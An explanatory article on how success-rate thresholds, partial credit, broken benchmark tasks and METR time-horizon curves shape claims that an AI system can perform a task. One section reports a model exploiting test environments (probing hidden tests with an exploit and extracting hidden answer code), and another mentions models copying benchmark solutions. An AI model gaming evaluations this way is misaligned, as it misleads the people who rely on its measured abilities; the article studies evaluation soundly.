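# Success-rate thresholds for deciding whether an AI system can perform a task

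## What a success rate measures

A success rate is the share of an AI system's attempts at a task, or a set of tasks, that succeed. Developers and outside testers use these rates to decide whether a system can do something, such as fix a bug in a program, file an expense claim or break into a computer. To turn a rate into a yes or no, they need a threshold, which is the lowest success rate at which they will say the system can do the task.

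A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, picks its words partly by chance. An agent (a language model that can also run commands, open files or click around a screen) may take a different route through the same task each time, and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Saying that a system "can do this task" could therefore mean that it has done the task once, that it usually does it, that nobody needs to check its work, or that it succeeds after forty tries at a high cost.

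### The basic terms

A task is a unit of work with a definite end. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, adds the condition that a task cannot trivially be split into independent pieces. By that rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An attempt is one independent run of the system on a task, from a fresh start. The success criterion determines whether an attempt succeeds, and may be a test program, a checklist or a human marker's judgement. The average success rate of a single attempt is called pass@1. A level is a named step on a published scale of AI capability or autonomy.

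People use success rates to support four kinds of claim. A capability claim is that a system can produce a result under stated conditions. An autonomy claim is that a person can leave the system to do a task without checking it or stepping in to help. A risk claim is that a system can, or cannot, do something dangerous. A deployment-readiness claim is that a system is reliable enough for a particular use.

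A single document often makes several kinds of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the company's flagship model of September 2026, makes a capability claim (Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a reverse-engineering test in a single attempt) and a risk claim (Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity). Its statement that customers can "delegate tasks with greater confidence" is close to an autonomy claim. The 88.0% score supports the capability claim but is only weak evidence for the autonomy claim.

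### One task and the average of many

Two systems with the same average success rate can behave quite differently. Suppose each scores 50% on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) that has 100 tasks. One system has an even chance of solving each task, so a user can't predict whether it will succeed, but a second try may well help. The other solves the same 50 tasks every time and never solves the rest. Retrying a failed task on that system wastes money, but the user can learn which tasks to do herself.

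Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put this formally. Each task has its own success probability, ρ, for a given system and a given way of marking. That probability is fixed, and nobody knows it exactly. Testers estimate it by making N attempts, counting the successes C and dividing C by N. The benchmark's pass@1 is the mean of these probabilities over all its tasks. In their example an agent meets one task 75% of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2; the rest of the time it meets another task, at which it succeeds with probability 0.8. The average is

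0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

and neither task has a success probability of 0.35. If the two tasks came up equally often, the average would rise to 0.5 without any change in the agent.

Real results fall between two extremes: a model that has a 50% chance on every task, and one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half. For each model it tests, METR publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore a fair summary of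 the whole group, but it poorly predicts how GPT-5 will do on most of the individual tasks.

Some tasks in an "always solved" group may be ones that the system would occasionally fail. METR currently makes six runs per task, and a system with a true success probability of 90% would pass all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The word "task" can also mean either one job or a type of job. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 33 types of office task on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle internal requests. Each type came in ten versions, with different records and field values. An agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 78.7%, but it handled all ten versions of only 40.6% of the types. The lower figure is more relevant to a manager who wants to hand over a whole type of request. If the agent had the same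 78.7% chance on every version, it would get through all ten only about 9% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the agent's successes were concentrated in some types, which it had more or less mastered.

An agent can get different results when it repeats the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent set-ups on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, with five runs per task. Depending on the set-up, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial and fail across runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls consistency across runs "outcome consistency" and treats it as a property to measure separately from average success.

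### What counts as a success

A success rate depends on which attempts count as successes, and people often disagree about that. The choice of success criterion can change a result more than any choice of threshold.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model put an exploit in an intermediate submission to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

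METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours and widened the interval to 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its recorded attempts were the same. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

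METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure suits a claim about autonomy well enough, since someone who hands over a job wants the work done. As a measure of capability it may be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and there is no way to tell from the record. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, because it mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test. To assess risk, METR relied on other evidence, namely the benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend. It judged from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, and would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

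A success rate includes passes obtained by cheating unless someone checks for them. Sediqin and colleagues took 84 recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam and checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same verdict again, whether the answer came from traceable computation, whether the agent reported its work truthfully, and whether the result held over repeated runs. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. The standard is strict, and the other 65 were not necessarily fake, because a pass was also rejected if the team could not re-run its grader. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 42.2% of 180 passes met the standard.

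A success rate also depends on how evaluators count runs in which the test equipment failed. Sediqin and colleagues exclude these runs. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that teach themselves to work in new environments, gives a zero to one task that never got a valid score after a set-up failure. With 82 tasks in the set, that choice can lower a system's score by up to 1.2 percentage points.

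### Partial and full credit

Long tasks raise the question of what to do with work that is mostly right. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 computer jobs, such as submitting a reimbursement claim from a pile of receipts, emails and bank records. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. The markers inspect the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so that each task i gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. Two different percentages come out of the same N tasks:

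- Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Full-completion (or binary) score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The benchmark's designers added partial credit because pass-or-fail marking gives zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed a last verification step. Partial credit is useful for seeing progress, but for the person who wanted the claim filed, a form with the wrong amount on it may be no better than an empty one. An agent's partial score can also be much higher than its completion rate. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent passed each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95% but it would complete only 25% of its tasks.

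| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline subset) | none given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

Systems can rank differently on the two scores. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but well behind it on full completion. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen-CUA-Max 21.2% for full completion, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8, and 53.3% for partial credit, slightly below it.

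OpenAI labels Astra's 72.6% as a partial score, so its nearest counterpart is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not Opus 4.8's 20.6%. The gap between 20.6% and 72.6% is therefore not evidence that computer use more than tripled in reliability over one summer. Even the 54.8% and 72.6% come from different versions of the test. Astra was tested only on the tasks in the August 8 release that work without internet access, of which there are 82 according to *RSIAgent*. Opus 4.8 was tested on all 108 tasks in an earlier release.

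Systems have also made real progress on completing whole tasks. Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores, lists 32.0% full completion on OSWorld 2.0 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, a figure Meta reported itself. But Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion. Someone who looks up "the OSWorld 2.0 score" will therefore get a different kind of number from each.

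### Broken tasks and the highest possible score

A system sometimes fails a task because the task itself is faulty. If a share d of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work, a system that solves all the others can score at most 1 − d, so no system can honestly meet a higher threshold.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model is given the code and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution.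 One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models found hard. That is about 82 defective problems out of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%. If those problems are truly impossible and the rest are all sound, the highest possible success rate is about 83.6%.

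Models have scored above the ceiling implied by the defective problems. R&D World (2026), in a table drawn from developers' documents, lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This may be partly because some defective problems are very difficult rather than impossible, since a model can guess the missing name. OpenAI's audit points to contamination as another explanation, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that had introduced the parameter. Scores above the ceiling may therefore be less trustworthy the higher they are.

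OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI had a stake in the result, since R&D World's table lists its GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on this test and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. But it published its method and counts, and the two reviews produced roughly similar counts.

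Some defects raise scores, so a 30% defect rate does not imply a 70% ceiling. When tests cover too little of the requested feature, an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the defect count, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark is broken in ways that could make a good system fail, which puts the ceiling at 75% to 77%. The 80.3% score is above that ceiling too, and copying may explain part of the excess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

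A few broken tasks in a benchmark matter little for a 50% threshold, but they can decide the result for a threshold near 100%. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work has pointed out that if defects limited a benchmark's best possible score to 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model, however capable, would be zero.

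## What published level definitions say about success rates

Most published definitions of AI levels contain no success rate, even though companies and researchers cite them when they announce that a system has reached a new stage. A tester who has decided what counts as a success and removed the broken tasks still needs a threshold, but usually can't take one from these definitions.

To check a claim that a system has reached a level, a second tester would need to know the required success rate, the number of attempts allowed, the time, money and computing power available, the people whose performance set the standard, and the share of tasks the system had to pass. Published definitions tend to specify the people more clearly than the rest.

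### Levels that compare AI with people

The best-known scale is in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It has six levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The lowest level is "No AI", followed by "Emerging", for a system that equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English.

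A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues mention 90% of tasks as an example of "most" but hesitate to adopt that or any other figure. They expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. In the same passage, though, they say that a system that passes "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark can be assumed to have reached the level, and a majority could be 51%. A system that reached the 50th percentile on 85 out of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI under an 80% rule but not under a 90% rule.

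The same paper uses reliability as a criterion without putting a number on it. Some researchers had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could do many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model which can write code or do maths but is "not reliably correct" doesn't perform well enough. They rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They didn't rate it Exceptional because it made errors such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers, but they didn't specify an acceptable error rate. A grader who failed every picture with a bad hand might have rated it lower than one who judged the average quality of the pictures.

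*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten areas of ability, such as mathematics, visual processing and working memory. Each area is worth 10 percentage points, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Those percentages are totals of points, not success rates. GPT-5's 57% includes all 10 points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 succeeds on 57% of attempts at anything.

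Graders have a good deal of freedom in deciding when to award points. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks with examples and say that anyone can test a system on them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They accept that graders may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

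*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this definition highly for specifying exactly which people set the standard. But the definition counts someone as a "well-educated adult" only if they have mastered all the tested abilities, so many college graduates would presumably score below 100%. The comparison also finds it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

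The total also depends on how the ten areas are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under averaging rules that differ in how much a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero, because that rule multiplies the ten scores before taking the tenth root and one of the scores is zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero, so this measure shows no progress between the two models. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total, since a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia.

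### Why a percentile is not a success rate

A system's percentile rank among people is different from its success rate, which is the share of its attempts that succeed. Suppose the task is to find a fault in an unfamiliar program within an hour, and 90% of skilled programmers manage it less than 65% of the time. A system that succeeds 67% of the time has passed the 90th percentile, which makes it an Expert at this task even though it fails one attempt in three.

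Now suppose the task is to copy a number from an invoice, and the median clerk gets it right 99.8% of the time. A system that gets it right 99% of the time falls short of Competent. An employer could perhaps let this lower-rated system work unchecked, but would have to check the work of the system rated Expert closely.

The relation between the two measures can be written down. For a task j, let Fⱼ(x) be the share of skilled adults whose success rate is x or lower. A percentile threshold q then corresponds to this success threshold:

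xⱼ = the lowest x for which Fⱼ(x) ≥ q

Each task has its own curve Fⱼ, so the same percentile corresponds to a different success threshold for each task. In the examples above, the 90th percentile for debugging is about 65%, while the 50th percentile for copying is 99.8%. Calculating xⱼ requires measuring how often many skilled people succeed at that task.

Percentiles have the advantage of adjusting to the difficulty of the work. They also suit essays and drawings, where quality varies by degree and there may be no clear line between success and failure. But if some people never fail at a task, no system can outperform them on success rate, so a claim of Superhuman performance has to rest on something else, such as speed.

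The number of attempts matters for percentiles as well. If the debugging system gets three independent attempts and a test program picks out any correct repair, its chance of success rises from 67% to about 96% (1 − 0.33³). Ranking that figure against programmers who had one attempt each would place the system far too high. The definitions of Competent, Expert and Exceptional have no rule against this. Morris and colleagues discuss the related problem of whether the people in the comparison may use tools. They leave it open, but suggest that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids.

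### Levels that describe who is in charge

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels from the car industry. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how the car and the driver divide the work. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a typically skilled driver could.

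J3016 assigns a level of driving automation based on what the manufacturer designed the car to do. It sets no crash rate for any level, so a badly made Level 4 system is still Level 4, and regulators have to judge its safety separately. This works well enough for the standard's purpose of making clear who should be watching the road. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, presents the driving levels as an example of how such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

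Scales for AI agents often borrow this structure. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a scale from L0 to L5, in which an L3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, and an L5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions. When a scale borrows the structure, a description of design can easily become a claim about ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes a scale whose top level is a system "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". This is a very strong claim about ability, and it means little without a success rate.

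Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep design and ability apart. Their five levels depend on the part the user plays:

- L1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or needs permission.
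- L5, observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, and nothing more.

The same agent can work at any of these levels. A developer can keep a highly capable agent at a low level by making it ask before every action, or let a much weaker one run alone if its job is simple enough. Morris and colleagues, who have a separate scale for autonomy, link capability and autonomy more closely. They say greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy without making it compulsory, and that full autonomy probably requires Exceptional AGI.

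Feng and colleagues do use a success threshold in their proposed test, which they call an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a threshold T on all the main tasks, it counts as L5. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent reaches T. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

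Feng and colleagues don't give a value for the threshold T, and an agent's level depends heavily on it. For example, an agent that completes each main task 85% of the time alone, 93% of the time with approvals and 98% of the time with advice would be L5 if T were 80%, L4 if T were 90%, and L3 if T were 95%. Feng and colleagues would like independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" that cap the level at which an agent may operate. Two such bodies could run the same tests on the same agent and assign it different levels because they chose different values of T.

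### OpenAI's levels and its research intern

OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, are kinds of system: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners can solve problems at a human level, agents can take actions, innovators can help with invention, and organisations can do the work of a whole organisation. The list is a rough road map, but it gives no way to tell when a system has reached a level. Its wording sets no success rate, so a program that books the right flight once in ten tries and one that always does so both count as agents.

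OpenAI's more recent milestone is narrower. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". This definition gives no success rate and does not specify what share of the tasks are that long.

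OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements". It used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents, looking at tasks whose outcomes it could determine. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But it didn't say what success rate would have counted as reaching the goal, so outsiders can't tell how close the system came to missing it. People also stepped in during many of the successful sessions, which the definition allows.

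The success rates exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 60 sessions out of 100 succeeded, 20 failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 75%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Excluding the unclear sessions is reasonable if they resemble the rest, but it overstates the success rate if failures are harder to recognise than successes.

The human comparison has also shifted. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in October 2025 an "intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September. The September definition measures the length of a task by a skilled researcher's time, but doesn't compare the quality of the work with an intern's. The nearest thing to such a comparison is an informal remark by Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, who told The Information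 that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown knows the work, so his opinion carries some weight, but it is one employee's preference and came without a count of successes or failures.

### The definitions side by side

The table covers the core wording of each definition and leaves out the benchmarks that people have attached to it.

| Definition | Success rate | Attempts | Budget | Human comparison | Share of tasks |
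|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, or all humans | "Most"; no figure |
| A Definition of AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No single rate | Not stated | Not stated, though speed is one of the ten areas | Well-educated adult | All, for a score of 100% |
| OpenAI's five levels | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Human-level problem solving, at level 2 only | Not stated |
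| Levels of Autonomy, assisted evaluation (Feng and colleagues) | T; no value given | Not stated | Not stated | None | All main tasks |
| SAE J3016 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Typically skilled driver, for the range of Level 5 | All driving within the set conditions |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Skilled researcher's time, for task length only | Not stated |

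None of the six definitions specifies a number of attempts or a budget, so a system that needs a week and thousands of dollars for a task could be given the same level as one that does it in a minute for a few cents.

### Definitions with numbers in them

Some scales do set numeric conditions. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets them for each of its five levels. AAI-0, the level for fixed office automation, requires a score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows. AAI-1, for agents built on language models, requires at least 0.5 on bounded tasks, and the agent must also use three or more tools with at least 60% success when conditions change slightly. AAI-2 adds self-improvement that lasts at least seven days in a row, and one of the conditions for AAI-3 is memory of a project over at least 30 days.

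The required score falls from 0.95 to 0.5 as the level rises, presumably because the tasks get harder. A system that scores 95% on one level's tasks is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 50% on another's. The 60% condition doesn't specify a number of attempts. If a tester ran only five, three successes would be enough, and a system with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 32% chance of getting at least three.

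*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) offers a template in which each level has a threshold for every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory or tool use. A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, under fixed resources. To reach a level, the system must meet the threshold in every family. A system that scored 95%, 90% and 40% on three sets of reasoning tests would score 40% for reasoning, although its average is 75%. The template addresses two of the gaps in the table, budgets and the share of tasks. However, one badly made test can keep a system at a lower level.

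The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will appear. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies that question and its resolution criteria, requires among other things that the system can "reliably pass" a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person. "Reliably" could mean passing nine conversations in ten or 99 in a hundred, so whoever resolves the question needs a further rule. Each criterion also has to be one that at least some humans can meet, a standard that may be far above or far below the median skilled adult.

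### Should a definition fix the rate?

The main argument for leaving the rate open is that a definition of general ability has to cover a huge number of tasks. A 90% threshold would be far too high for proving new theorems, where the best mathematicians fail most of the time, and dangerously low for entering drug doses. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark because the job was so complex and needed many more points of view. A fixed figure also tends to become attached to a fixed test, and tests become less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. Hendrycks and colleagues expect their task descriptions to last longer than any automated dataset, because testers can replace a leaked or outdated test with a better one.

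But levels exist largely so that people can compare systems. Morris and colleagues wanted to provide "a common language" for comparing models and assessing risks, which is hard if two developers can both announce a Competent system after applying different rules. Google DeepMind seems to have recognized the problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from the company, states that without better evidence behind the idea of AGI, researchers struggle to explain how far AI has come and policymakers struggle to govern it well. Leaving the threshold open also tempts developers to choose one after seeing the results, so that their system passes.

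Variety among tasks is a good reason not to set a single success rate for everything, but a tester who applies a definition to particular tasks knows what they are and should name a rate for them. The Kardashev-style scale usefully requires one of its own thresholds, a minimum rate of self-improvement, to be public before the audit period begins. Testers could treat success rates the same way. Feng and colleagues' T might be 80% for an agent that sorts receipts and 99% for one that pays them, as long as the tester publishes both figures before the first run.

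## Choosing between 50%, 80% and 99%

Testers often choose between success rates of 50%, 80% and 99%, and the choice can change the result greatly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025. That was the longest METR had recorded at that point, but the model's 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A 99% time horizon would be shorter still, but METR doesn't publish one, and any estimate depends heavily on the shape of curve the estimator assumes.

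### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 170 tasks. One of the shortest was to pick out the shell script from four file names, which took people 3 seconds. A much longer one, at 8 hours, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

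Kwa and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. The curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 5 hours to 10. They adapted the idea from item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly.

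Let t be the length of a task, t₅₀ the model's 50% time horizon and p its chance of success. The curve is then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ t₅₀ − log₂ t)

The left-hand side is the logit of p, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The slope, b, is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals t₅₀, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even. To find the time horizon at any other success rate q, put q in place of p and t_q in place of t, and rearrange:

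log₂ t_q = log₂ t₅₀ − logit(q) / b

METR uses natural logarithms throughout, which changes the value of the slope but not the time horizons.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at higher thresholds

The two published figures for Opus 4.5, 289 minutes and 27 minutes, are enough to work out its slope. Both come from METR's original set of tasks, which METR has since enlarged. The logit of 80% is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.386, and 289 minutes is 3.42 doublings of 27 minutes. So

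b = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

With this slope, the odds of success rise by about half each time the task halves in length. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, takes 3.4 halvings from the 50% horizon. Reaching 90%, or 9 to 1, takes 5.4 halvings, which brings the horizon down to about 7 minutes. Reaching 99%, or 99 to 1, takes 11.3 halvings, which brings it down to about 7 seconds.

METR doesn't endorse the 7-second figure, which comes from extending the formula far beyond the results that support it. One of the main researchers behind the method says that METR cannot fit time horizons at 99% or above without a much larger and better benchmark, with about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

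The same formula can also reverse the order of two models. METR originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of about 0.70. Opus 4.5's horizon is almost five times as long at 50%. At 90%, the formula gives both models about 7 minutes. At 99%, it gives the older model 38 seconds and Opus 4.5 only 7 seconds. Opus 4.5 is unlikely to have been worse than its predecessor at tasks that take a person half a minute, and there are good reasons to doubt the curve.

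### Why the 80% figure depends on the 50% one

The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers for each model, t₅₀ and b, and METR fits both to all the model's results at once. The 80% horizon therefore depends on results from tasks of every length. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. The METR researcher calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought", added as a check on the main result. He would prefer a more flexible curve but says there aren't enough tasks to fit one with more than a couple of extra parameters.

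Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect. METR fits the curve that makes the observed results most probable, scoring each curve by the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives those results. A failure lowers the score by 0.7 (from ln 0.5) if the curve predicted even odds, and by 6.9 (from ln 0.001) if it predicted a 99.9% chance of success. Language models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the best fit is a flatter curve that predicts more of those failures. A flatter curve tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one.

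To measure this effect, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, because a handful of failures on easy tasks had accounted for much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

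Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which flattened its curves. This lowered the 80% horizons of models in general and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest ones. The Opus 4.5 figures of 289 and 27 minutes predate the correction. Errors in the human times probably flatten the curves too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is possible.

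The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is probably somewhat too low. The 50% horizon is also imprecise, since METR's 95% confidence interval for it runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But a large gap between the two horizons is not unusual. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation for why success rates fall as tasks get longer. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. A radioactive atom likewise has the same chance of decaying in each minute, so the 50% time horizon corresponds to the half-life. The model would make sense if a long task were a chain of small steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the attempt.

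On this model, an agent's chance of success halves with every additional t₅₀ of task length, so q = 0.5^(t_q / t₅₀). Taking logarithms gives

t_q = t₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

To get the 80% horizon, the formula multiplies the 50% horizon by 0.32. It has no slope to adjust, so this ratio is the same for every AI system, and it is higher than any in the range Kwa and colleagues found. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly close to the measured 15. For Opus 4.5 it predicts 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27.

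Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It has an extra number, k, for whether the risk of failure changes over time:

t_q = t₅₀ × (ln(q) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original one. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Every model had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6. Agents therefore do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than Ord's original formula predicts.

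Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k because of its wide gap between 50% and 80%, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. He suspects there is too little data on any single model to say why.

The table applies the three formulas to Opus 4.5. The logistic and Weibull curves pass through both published figures, which requires a k of about 0.48 for the Weibull curve. The constant-hazard curve uses only the 50% figure.

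| Required success rate | Logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |

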